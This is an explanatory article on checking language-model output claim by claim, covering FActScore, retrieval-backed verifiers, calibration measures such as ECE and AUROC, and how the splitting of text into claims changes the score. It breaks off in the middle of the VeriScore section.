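# Checking AI-generated text claim by claim: FActScore, retrieval-backed verification and the uncertainty of single claims

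## Why check a long answer claim by claim?

Claim-by-claim checking measures how much of a text by a large language model is correct. Such a model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting one word or word fragment after another, and the result can read just as smoothly when it is false. Researchers usually call the false parts hallucinations. Claim-by-claim checking breaks an answer into short claims that each carry one piece of information, looks up evidence for each claim, and judges whether the evidence supports it. Researchers use the results to compare models and to estimate how far a reader should trust each claim.

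Take an answer about an invented chemist:

> Ilse Brandvold was a Norwegian chemist, born in Bergen in 1911. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1958 and later taught at the University of Oslo.

The two sentences make six claims, about her nationality, profession, birthplace, birth year, Nobel Prize and Oslo post. Suppose Brandvold was in fact born in 1913 and never won a Nobel Prize. The other four claims are true. A grader who can only mark the whole answer right or wrong has to mark it wrong, and would give the same mark to an answer that got all six claims wrong. Grading each sentence separately doesn't help either, because both sentences mix an error with something true.

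In *FActScore*, the paper that made claim-by-claim checking a standard measure, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time. In 40% of the sentences, some claims were supported and others were not. Earlier evaluations had either added a label for partial support, which annotators can easily disagree on, or required every piece of information to be supported, which treats a mostly right answer the same as a mostly wrong one. A grade that requires every claim to be correct is even harsher on long answers. If each claim had a 97% chance of being correct, independently of the rest, an answer with 35 claims (about the average for those ChatGPT biographies) would be free of errors only about a third of the time.

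Two models can rank differently depending on whether we count incorrect claims or answers that contain them. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. This is weak evidence about the two models, because the differences are small and the count of answers covers only major errors, but it shows why a developer would want both numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still reports both, using a grading model with web access. On three deliberately difficult sets of prompts, it reports factual error rates roughly 60% lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant.

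Someone who has to act on an answer needs to know where the errors are more than how many there are. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a reader given a confidence of 0.7 for a whole answer can't tell which sentence to trust. With a score for each claim, the reader could accept some claims, look up others and drop the rest.

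The evidence so far suggests that seeing finer scores may not make readers more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for its reasoning steps, scores for individual words, or no scores. Word-level scores made people agree with the model more often. Scores for reasoning steps, probably the closest of these to scores for claims, led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided. No version reliably improved accuracy. However, all the scores came from the answering model itself, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a score backed by retrieved evidence.

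### Split, retrieve, judge, add up

The method has four steps. *Splitting* (decomposition) divides the answer into claims and usually rewrites each one to make sense alone, so "She won the Nobel Prize" becomes "Ilse Brandvold won the Nobel Prize". Researchers call this rewriting decontextualisation. *Retrieving* searches a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia or the web, for passages relevant to the claim. In *judging*, a verifier, typically another language model, reads the passages and returns a verdict. *Adding up* gives the factual precision, which is the share of claims that the source supports. For Brandvold that is 4/6, or 67%, if the source covers all six claims. FActScore is essentially this share averaged over many answers.

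Judging a claim against evidence depends on entailment. One text entails another if a person who accepts the first has to accept the second. "Brandvold taught chemistry in Oslo from 1950 to 1974" entails "Brandvold taught in Oslo", but not the reverse. Classifiers for this relation label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the first text neither entails nor contradicts the second. For the Oslo example, a classifier might return probabilities of 0.96 for entailment, 0.03 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction.

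Real pairs of passage and claim are often less clear. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) studied systems that fetch documents before answering. One passage stated that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model's answer gave that period as the *best* time to harvest. A program that scores how well a passage supports a claim, from 0 to 1, gave this one 0.61. For the two models they examined, more than 40% of claims scored between 0.1 and 0.9.

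### Two places from which confidence can come

A verdict of "supported" or "not supported" is coarse, and a reader may want a confidence score from 0 to 1 that the claim is correct. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) group the methods for producing such a score by the source of the knowledge they use. Internal methods use only the answering model, through the probabilities it gives to its words, the agreement among its repeated answers, or the confidence it states when prompted. External methods use something outside that model, such as a knowledge source, a second model or human feedback.

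Measuring a model's internal uncertainty requires no search. In the tests by Fadeeva and colleagues, reading the word probabilities added less than 0.1 second to a short answer that took 2.2 seconds to produce. Checking an outside source takes longer, but it can correct the model. The source can also be used to label claims as correct or incorrect. *Think Through Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper about training models to attach a confidence to each claim, takes its labels from external knowledge and treats the confidence as the model's internal belief.

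Comparing confidences with such labels can test two different things. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the observed share of correct claims: of all claims with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts $n$ claims into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size:

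$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose that five claims have confidence 0.9 and four of them are correct, while another five have confidence 0.6 and two of them are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. A perfect score is 0, but Yang and colleagues note that a useless method can reach it. Six of these ten claims are correct, so giving all ten a confidence of 0.6 brings the ECE to 0, even though the reader can't use those scores to decide which claims to doubt.

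AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) fills this gap by measuring how well the scores rank correct claims above incorrect ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The same ten claims, with their original scores, form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect claim. The correct claim scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Giving every claim 0.6 would make every pair a tie and lower the AUROC to 0.5, the same as random guessing. Halving all the original scores would leave the AUROC at 0.71 but raise the ECE to 0.225.

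ECE and AUROC can rank the same methods differently. Abbasli and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on trivia questions. Their claim-level method had an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.623. A simple baseline, the average probability of the answer's words, had a much worse ECE of 0.090 but a better AUROC of 0.765. The claim-level method is therefore the better choice here for estimating how many claims are wrong, while the baseline is probably better for someone who only has time to check the most doubtful answers.

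### What each source of confidence can miss

A model's answers tend to vary more when it is uncertain (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*), so agreement among repeated answers works as a signal. But a model can be consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly. When all 15 repeated the error, a detector based on disagreement among answers had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

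That collapse follows almost from the definition, since such a detector can't find errors that never vary. Asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked worse on the repeated errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75 against 0.67 to 0.85. Varying errors became rarer in larger models, but repeated errors did not. These were open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, answering short questions, so the trend may not hold for current systems. Repeated errors were fairly specific to each model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made repeated errors, so a second model can help detect some of them.

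Other measures of certainty can also miss confident errors. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of wrong answers from models that had the relevant knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some confident errors recur across different settings, so they are hard to attribute to chance in sampling. Abbasli and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4o, and the method's ECE rose from 0.006 on trivia to 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions and false premises. They conclude that confidence alone is unreliable on such questions and that a system needs outside evidence or active cross-examination.

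An outside source can fail in a different way, by not containing the relevant fact. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that annotators had marked as not supported by Wikipedia. For seven of them, the annotators had to consider a whole page, often because it lacked something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. One answer credited the actress Julia Faye with a part in *Cleopatra* (1934), but her page and the film's page did not mention each other. Such an absence is reasonable evidence against a film credit, but much weaker evidence against another claim they examined, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, because an encyclopedia could easily leave that out.

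A claim can also seem unsupported because the evidence is on a page that wasn't checked. Three of the 30 verdicts were annotation errors, typically because the subject's own page lacked the information. In one case, the page about the newspaper *Românul* confirmed that Zamfir Arbore had worked there, but Arbore's own page did not. A verifier with only two labels marks a claim "not supported" both when the evidence contradicts it and when the evidence doesn't address it, so that verdict alone does not show that the claim is false.

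### True, supported and faithful

It follows that "supported" and "true" are different properties, and systems that read documents before answering add another. A claim is *true* if it matches the facts. It is *supported* if a particular knowledge source backs it. It is *faithful* if the documents in the model's prompt entail it. Suppose that the model wrote the Brandvold biography with a university web page in its prompt, that the page misprints her birth year as 1911, and that a checker then uses an encyclopedia:

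| Claim | True? | Supported by the encyclopedia? | Faithful to the web page? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born in 1911 | No | No, it gives 1913 | Yes, the page has the misprint |
| Born in Bergen | Yes | Yes | No, the page omits her birthplace |
| Taught in Oslo | Yes | No, it omits the post | Yes |
| Won the 1958 Nobel Prize | No | No | No |

The same steps can measure support or faithfulness, which is probably one reason people confuse them. According to *Listen to the Context* (2025), a paper on answering climate questions, both checks split an answer into claims, retrieve evidence and judge each claim against it, and they differ mainly in the evidence. A faithfulness check uses the passages that the model received, while a factuality check runs a new search of a knowledge base for each claim.

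Fadeeva and colleagues labelled claims for truth and faithfulness separately. Across four small models, 89% to 91% of the claims were true and only 35% to 45% were faithful to the retrieved passages. The prompt had asked the models to draw half of their claims from their own knowledge, so much of this gap is there by design, and it should not be read as a typical rate. Still, a checker that treated every unfaithful claim as an error would have rejected a great many true statements. Their own method keeps the properties apart:

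$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

If a claim is 80% likely to be faithful to the documents, and would be true with probability 0.95 if faithful and 0.6 if not, its confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. The documents can't supply the 0.6, so for long answers the method takes it from the model's word probabilities with the documents removed from the prompt. Google DeepMind (2025) also scores models separately on grounding (staying with a supplied document), answering from memory and answering with search. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering with search and 35% fewer when answering from memory.

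### Where the method came from

Splitting text into claims and judging those claims both predate chatbots. Min and colleagues liken their claims to the "content units" that Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau described in 2004 for evaluating summaries by the information they contain, regardless of wording. Judging comes from automated fact verification, in which systems check a claim against Wikipedia or the scientific literature. Those claims were usually single sentences written by people, so they needed little or no splitting. From 2020 onwards, several groups broke longer sentences and texts into parts before verifying them, and FActScore extended this to whole answers by language models. The idea of judging a claim relative to a chosen source also comes from fact verification, where researchers adopted it because they had found that sources fairly often conflict.

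## How does FActScore turn an answer into a score?

FActScore averages twice, first over the claims in an answer and then over the answers that a model gave. For an answer $y$ with $n$ claims, the definition by Min and colleagues amounts to

$$f(y) = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}$$

where $v_i$ equals 1 if the knowledge source supports claim $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If $\mathcal{M}_x$ is the answer of model $\mathcal{M}$ to prompt $x$, the model's score over a set of prompts $\mathcal{X}$ is

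$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\bigl[f(\mathcal{M}_x)\mid\mathcal{M}_x\text{ responds}\bigr]$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average. A short answer therefore has as much weight as a long one. Suppose a model writes one biography with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another with 40 claims, 20 of them supported. Its FActScore is the mean of 90% and 50%, or 70%, although the source supports only 29 of the 50 claims (58%).

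The condition "responds" excludes refusals from the score. A model therefore isn't penalized for refusing when it lacks information about a person, but it can also raise its score by refusing hard prompts. Shorter answers can raise the score too, because the formula doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of claims alongside the score.

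The definition assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because this pair comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims they examined, however, five were matters of opinion, such as a journalist's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman, which the system had copied from Wikipedia as if it were fact. Another of the 30 was about the film *Kick*, for which Wikipedia lists one award to its director in a table but several in the text.

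Equal weighting is probably the least realistic of the three. In one biography from the study, a single sentence credited Ylona Garcia with appearances in several television shows and named three of them. It became eight claims, which annotators labelled as follows (with one long title shortened):

| Claim | Label |
| --- | --- |
| Garcia has been in various TV shows | Supported |
| Garcia was in *ASAP* | Supported |
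| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight claims are supported, so the sentence scores 50%. The trivial claim that *ASAP* is a TV show counts as much as an acting credit. The two irrelevant claims elaborate on appearances that Wikipedia doesn't support. If Garcia was never in *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, her biography has no reason to explain what it is, so the annotators didn't check that claim. Irrelevant claims still count toward the total in the published scores, although the paper describes them as claims to remove from the biography without checking. Leaving out the two in this example would raise the score to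 4/6, or 67%.

### What human annotators found

Min and colleagues drew 183 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and spread them evenly over 20 categories (five levels of fame in each of four world regions). They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each person. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, rarely refused, and PerplexityAI could search the web. Freelance annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each answer, and a separate group checked each claim against English Wikipedia. The average answer contained 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and cost $4 to annotate.

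| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Refused to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Irrelevant | 14.0% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Not supported | 43.2% | 27.5% | 11.1% |
| Supported | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| **FActScore** | **42.5%** | **58.3%** | **71.5%** |

The four shares in each column add up to 100%, apart from rounding. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts, and 50.0/85.8 gives its score of 58.3%. The 85.8% includes irrelevant claims, so they lower the score just as unsupported claims do. Without them, ChatGPT would score about 50.0/77.5, or 65%.

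The choice matters most for PerplexityAI, whose score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%. More than half of its shortfall from 100% comes from irrelevant claims, which may well be true, so a FActScore of 71.5% doesn't mean that 28.5% of the claims are false. About a quarter of its answers contained off-topic material, compared with around 1% for the other two systems, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt. In one such mix-up, the prompt asked about John Estes and the answer described the actor William Estes.

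All three systems did worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could look things up. A score depends heavily on whom the prompts ask about, so an average over people spread evenly across levels of fame is a poor guide to performance on prompts that mostly ask about famous people.

Rarity also affects how certain a score is. ChatGPT's answers contained about 5,400 claims about only 157 people, and claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models with synthetic text, still uses the same score, the share of claims that are supported, with a newer model as the judge. It computes margins of error by resampling whole topics, because resampling single claims would make the scores look more precise than they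 are.

Precision also declined towards the end of an answer. Min and colleagues suggested that this was probably because biographies open with information common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, studied the decline in GPT-4o's biographies of the same 183 people. They searched Google for any claim that Wikipedia didn't support, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. Precision was 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500.

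Errors did not seem to spread much. Zhao and colleagues altered facts in the first sentence of each biography, which lowered that sentence's precision from 97% to 83%, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the biography had a precision of 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left alone. This is a fairly mild test, because a wrong birth date is unlikely to lead to a wrong film credit. But errors also spread little in the unaltered answers. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no significant effect on later ones. Precision also fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several. Zhao and colleagues conclude that precision falls mainly because the model runs short of facts. It gives the ones it has learned best first and has to fill a longer answer with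 ones it has learned less well.

### Estimating the score automatically

At $4 per answer, checking 500 biographies by a single new model would cost $2,000. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, in which InstructGPT splits each sentence into claims and a verifier accepts or rejects each claim. It has no separate label for irrelevant claims. They compared four kinds of verifier:

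- *No context*: a language model sees only the claim, followed by "True or False?", and has to answer from memory.
- *Retrieval*: a search program picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and the language model reads them before answering the same question.
- *Nonparametric probability*: a separate model hides each word or word fragment of the claim in turn and uses text from Wikipedia to estimate how likely the hidden piece is. The verifier accepts the claim if the average probability is above 0.3.
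- *Combined*: the verifier accepts a claim only if both retrieval and nonparametric probability accept it.

FActScore used either ChatGPT or Inst-LLaMA, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, as its language model. With Inst-LLaMA, the program compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". ChatGPT's probabilities weren't available, so the program looked for one of the two words in its reply.

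The table gives each verifier's estimated score for each of the three systems, with the difference from the human score in percentage points. ChatGPT appears both as a system under test and as a verifier.

| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Inst-LLaMA, no context | 49.6 (+7.1) | 50.5 (−7.8) | 36.8 (−34.7) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) |
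| Nonparametric probability | 57.3 (+14.8) | 72.0 (+13.7) | 72.9 (+1.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, combined | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no context | 82.1 (+39.6) | 90.1 (+31.7) | 74.8 (+3.3) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) |
| ChatGPT, combined | 37.3 (−5.2) | 53.6 (−4.7) | 62.8 (−8.7) |

Evidence makes a large difference. Without it, ChatGPT gave its own biographies 90%, where human annotators gave them 58%.

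Min and colleagues claim an error rate of less than 2%, but no single verifier in the table achieves that for all three systems. The combined method with Inst-LLaMA differs from the human score by 0.4 to 1.4 points for ChatGPT and InstructGPT, but by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. Getting below 2 points for PerplexityAI requires a different verifier, such as retrieval with ChatGPT, which is off by 5 to 7 points on the other two systems. Min and colleagues could pick the best verifier for each system because they already had the human scores, which someone testing a new model doesn't have. The paper advises such users to run both of its preferred verifiers and report how well the results correlate.

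Some of the errors in the table are also less impressive than they look. Tossing a coin for every claim would give each system 50% and miss ChatGPT's human score by 8.3 points, about half the error of Inst-LLaMA with retrieval. That verifier also ranks ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, the reverse of the human ranking. The only test outside biographies used ChatGPT's summaries of just ten research papers on language processing. The estimated score was 73.6%, against 66.2% from human checking.

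Correlation is also a weak safeguard. Min and colleagues ran their two preferred verifiers, retrieval with ChatGPT and the combined method with Inst-LLaMA, on biographies of 500 other people, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Yet in the figures they published with their software, the ChatGPT verifier gives GPT-4 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%, while the Inst-LLaMA verifier gives them 59.9% and 60.4%. The scores for these models differ by 11 to 13 points between verifiers, and the ranking is reversed. Correlation can still be high because subtracting 13 points from every score wouldn't change it, and swapping two neighbours at the top barely changes it when the models' scores range from about 17% to 73%.

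*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the procedure with open models and produced a third set of scores. It gives GPT-4 50.1% and ChatGPT 46.5% on the same answers, again with a correlation above 0.99. GPT-4's biographies therefore have three published scores, roughly 73%, 60% and 50%, and the differences come entirely from the estimator.

Lage and Ostermann also tested four open models as verifiers on the original human labels. Their estimates of InstructGPT's score ranged from 42.8% to 67.1%, compared with 42.5% from human annotators. Qwen came closest, but it underestimated PerplexityAI's score by 18.9 points. Min and colleagues had also found, with older verifiers, that a verifier that is accurate on one system's text may be inaccurate on another's.

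The official software also departs from the formula in ways that can change a score. By default, it penalises answers with fewer than 10 claims by multiplying their score by $e^{1-10/n}$, where $n$ is the number of claims. An answer with five claims, all of them supported, would score 37% instead of 100%, though the software also reports the score without this penalty. It doesn't detect refusals unless the user switches that on, so it may split and grade a refusal as if it were a biography. The software costs about $1 per 100 sentences, far less than human annotation, but its scores are hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

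Later evaluations have often kept the prompts and replaced the rest. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning model o3 lists only the claims relevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then search the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure. When the model under test has no web access, the error rate on FActScore's prompts is 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and 24.2% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web access, the rates are 1.0% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Subtracting gpt-5-thinking's 3.7% from 100% gives 96.3%, compared with ChatGPT's score of 58.3% in 2023. Models have certainly improved, but the difference between these two numbers doesn't show by how much, because they come from different judges, sources and rules about irrelevant claims.

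### A nearly correct total can hide many wrong verdicts

Everything so far compares totals, but a verifier can get a total right while misjudging many single claims. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 claims are true, the source supports exactly those 600, and a verifier accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It accepts 540 true claims and 80 false ones, so it reports a factual precision of 62%, only 2 points too high. But 140 of its verdicts are wrong, and a reader who deleted every claim it rejected would lose 60 true claims and keep 80 false ones.

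In general, if a share $p$ of the claims is true and the verifier accepts true claims at rate $s$ and false claims at rate $u$, it reports

$$\hat{p} = s\,p + u\,(1-p)$$

The total is exactly right when the verifier accepts as many false claims as it rejects true ones. For this verifier, that happens when two thirds of the claims are true. A model with 90% true claims would score 83%, and one with 30% would score 41%. The verifier therefore underrates good models and overrates bad ones, and it shrinks a 10-point difference between two models to 7 points.

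This may partly explain why the combined method with Inst-LLaMA underestimated PerplexityAI, the system with the highest human score. It can't be the full explanation, because a verifier with fixed acceptance rates can never widen the gap between two models' scores, and this one widened the gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT from 15.8 to 17.6 points. Its acceptance rates therefore probably vary with the text it checks.

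Min and colleagues graded the verifier's individual verdicts with an F1 score for finding unsupported claims. F1 combines precision ($P$), the share of rejected claims that lack support, with recall ($R$), the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The verifier in the example rejects 380 claims, of which 320 are false. There are 400 false claims in all, so $P$ = 84%, $R$ = 80% and F1 = 82%.

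On this measure, ChatGPT with retrieval did better than the combined method with Inst-LLaMA for every system. Its F1 was 87.5% on InstructGPT's claims, 80.2% on ChatGPT's and 65.8% on PerplexityAI's, compared with 83.2%, 70.5% and 53.3% for the combined method. Yet the combined method's totals were closer to the human totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. F1 depends on how common errors are, so the lower values for PerplexityAI don't necessarily mean that the two verifiers judged its claims less well. Rejecting every claim would score 71.4% on InstructGPT's claims and 30.9% on PerplexityAI's.

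ChatGPT's totals are worse because most of its errors were acceptances of unsupported claims, so they added up instead of cancelling out. A second verifier for the same 1,000 claims could accept 99% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones. It would make only 106 wrong verdicts, compared with the first verifier's 140, and its F1 would be higher, at 85%. But 100 of its 106 errors would be false claims that it accepted, so it would report a factual precision of 69.4%, which is 9.4 points too high. The first verifier was off by only 2 points.

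Inst-LLaMA with retrieval alone also accepted too many claims. The combined method corrected this by accepting a claim only if the nonparametric method accepted it too. For example, Inst-LLaMA accepted the unsupported claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even with retrieved passages, apparently because of his name. The nonparametric method rejected it based on a passage that calls him Canadian. The second check removes many such errors but also rejects more claims that do have support, and for InstructGPT and ChatGPT the two kinds of error roughly balanced. With ChatGPT as the verifier, adding the same check turned an overestimate of 5 to 7 points for these two systems into an underestimate of about 5, and slightly lowered F1.

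FActScore's verdicts on single claims were even less reliable in a test that used a broader source of evidence. Zhao and colleagues had people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies, and the automatic FActScore agreed with the majority verdict on only 70% of them. The researchers attribute this mainly to FActScore's reliance on a single Wikipedia page.

The better verifier therefore depends on the purpose. In 2023, ChatGPT with retrieval was the better of the two for marking doubtful claims for a reader, despite its inflated totals. A known bias does less harm in an average over many answers, because it can be removed. Solving the formula above for $p$ gives $(\hat{p}-u)/(s-u)$, which in the first example is (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70, or 60%. The acceptance rates would need to be measured on a hand-labelled sample of the new model's own claims, since rates from another model's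 text may not apply.

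## What counts as one claim, and how much does the split matter?

Even a verifier that never made a mistake could give one text several different scores, because factual precision depends on how finely someone splits the text. Take a one-sentence version of the invented biography:

> Ilse Brandvold, a Norwegian chemist born in Bergen in 1911, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1958 and taught at the University of Oslo.

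As before, Brandvold was really born in 1913 and never won the prize, and the knowledge source supports everything else.

| Split | Claims | Supported | Factual precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole sentence as one claim | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| One claim per phrase ("born in Bergen in 1911" stays together) | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| One claim per fact | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| The six facts, plus: she was born, she taught, the Nobel Prize is a prize, the University of Oslo is a university | 10 | 8 | 80% |

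The sentence has the same two errors in every row. A finer split raises the score when the extra claims are true, but lowers it when they are false. For example, splitting the false prize claim in the six-fact version into three ("won a Nobel Prize", "won a prize for chemistry", "won a prize in 1958") gives eight claims, four of them supported, and the score falls from 67% to 50%.

Real splitters differ by at least this much. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tested several on short passages that each combined two claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, split each passage into 10.8 claims on average with FActScore's instructions and 2.5 with those from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). Many of the extra claims are probably trivial or overlapping. Song and colleagues give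 an example from SAFE, a 2024 system that reuses FActScore's instructions. SAFE produced separate claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last were false, the four claims would still score 75%.

### What a good split has to do

Magomere and colleagues list five requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim should be the size that the verifier handles best, and evidence should be able to prove or disprove it. The original sentence has to entail every claim, so that the splitter adds nothing. Together, the claims have to cover everything checkable in the sentence. Each claim also has to make sense alone. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) adds that no two claims should be nearly identical.

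None of this settles how much information one claim should contain. Tran and colleagues split a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the physics Nobel Prize in 1921 into two claims, each with its date. A finer splitter would make each date a separate claim. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim. If the year were wrong, that claim would score 0%, whereas separate claims about the founder, the year and the place would score 67%.

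The Einstein example also shows that a split can meet one requirement and fail another. The second claim was "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." A program checked that every name appeared somewhere in the split, and this check passed because the first claim contained "Albert Einstein." A separate check of each claim flagged the pronoun, and the program replaced it with the name.

Capturing everything a sentence says can make it harder to avoid repetition among the claims. Three researchers on Magomere's team judged splits of 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced each split. FActScore's splits were about as complete as the best of the others, but almost all contained overlapping claims.

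### How much context should a claim carry?

A claim is ambiguous if it isn't decontextualised enough to be understood on its own. For example, FActScore's method extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A search program can't identify the actor from that sentence. Adding his name solves this, unless several people share it.

If a splitter adds too much context to a claim, the claim includes facts that belong in other claims. Suppose the splitter rewrites "She taught at the University of Oslo" as "Ilse Brandvold, the chemist born in Bergen in 1911, taught at the University of Oslo." She did teach there, but a strict verifier has to reject the claim because the birth year is wrong. If the splitter added the same description to all six claims, that one error would lower the score to 0%.

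According to Magomere and colleagues, *Molecular Facts* (2024), by Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett, aims for the smallest claims that still make sense alone. Claimify, which Dasha Metropolitansky and Jonathan Larson described in 2025, selects checkable content, resolves ambiguities and then extracts claims. DnDScore, also from 2025, examines how splitting and decontextualisation affect each other. Pipelines with several stages add cost and delay, so Magomere and colleagues have a model do the steps in one call. It finds the checkable part of a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, notes any relationships the split has to preserve, and then splits it. If the surrounding text doesn't resolve an ambiguity, the model is supposed to report this instead of guessing.

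Decontextualisation matters less once a verifier has the right document. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small, cheap verifier, GPT-4 rewrote sentences from seven datasets so that they could stand alone. It changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, and the accuracy of eight verifiers stayed the same or fell by up to 1.4 percentage points. A verifier can usually identify "he" from a page about Einstein, but a search engine given only "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" has much less to go on. According to the paper, rewriting is still likely to be important for search.

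### VeriScore: extracting only what evidence can settle

FActScore's instructions turn every statement into a claim. This works fairly well for biographies, which consist mostly of names, dates and events, but other answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. One answer in Song and colleagues' paper compared the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. No source can confirm this comparison, so a checker that extracts it as a claim will probably count it against the model.

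VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims*, each of which describes "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as times and places. A language model extracts the claims from one sentence of the answer at a time. Its input also includes up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Each claim then becomes a Google query. The verifier checks the claim against up to ten search results and accepts it only if they support every part of it.

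The score also takes account of how much an answer covers, which FActScore's formula doesn't. For an answer with $n$ claims, of which the search results support $S$,

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

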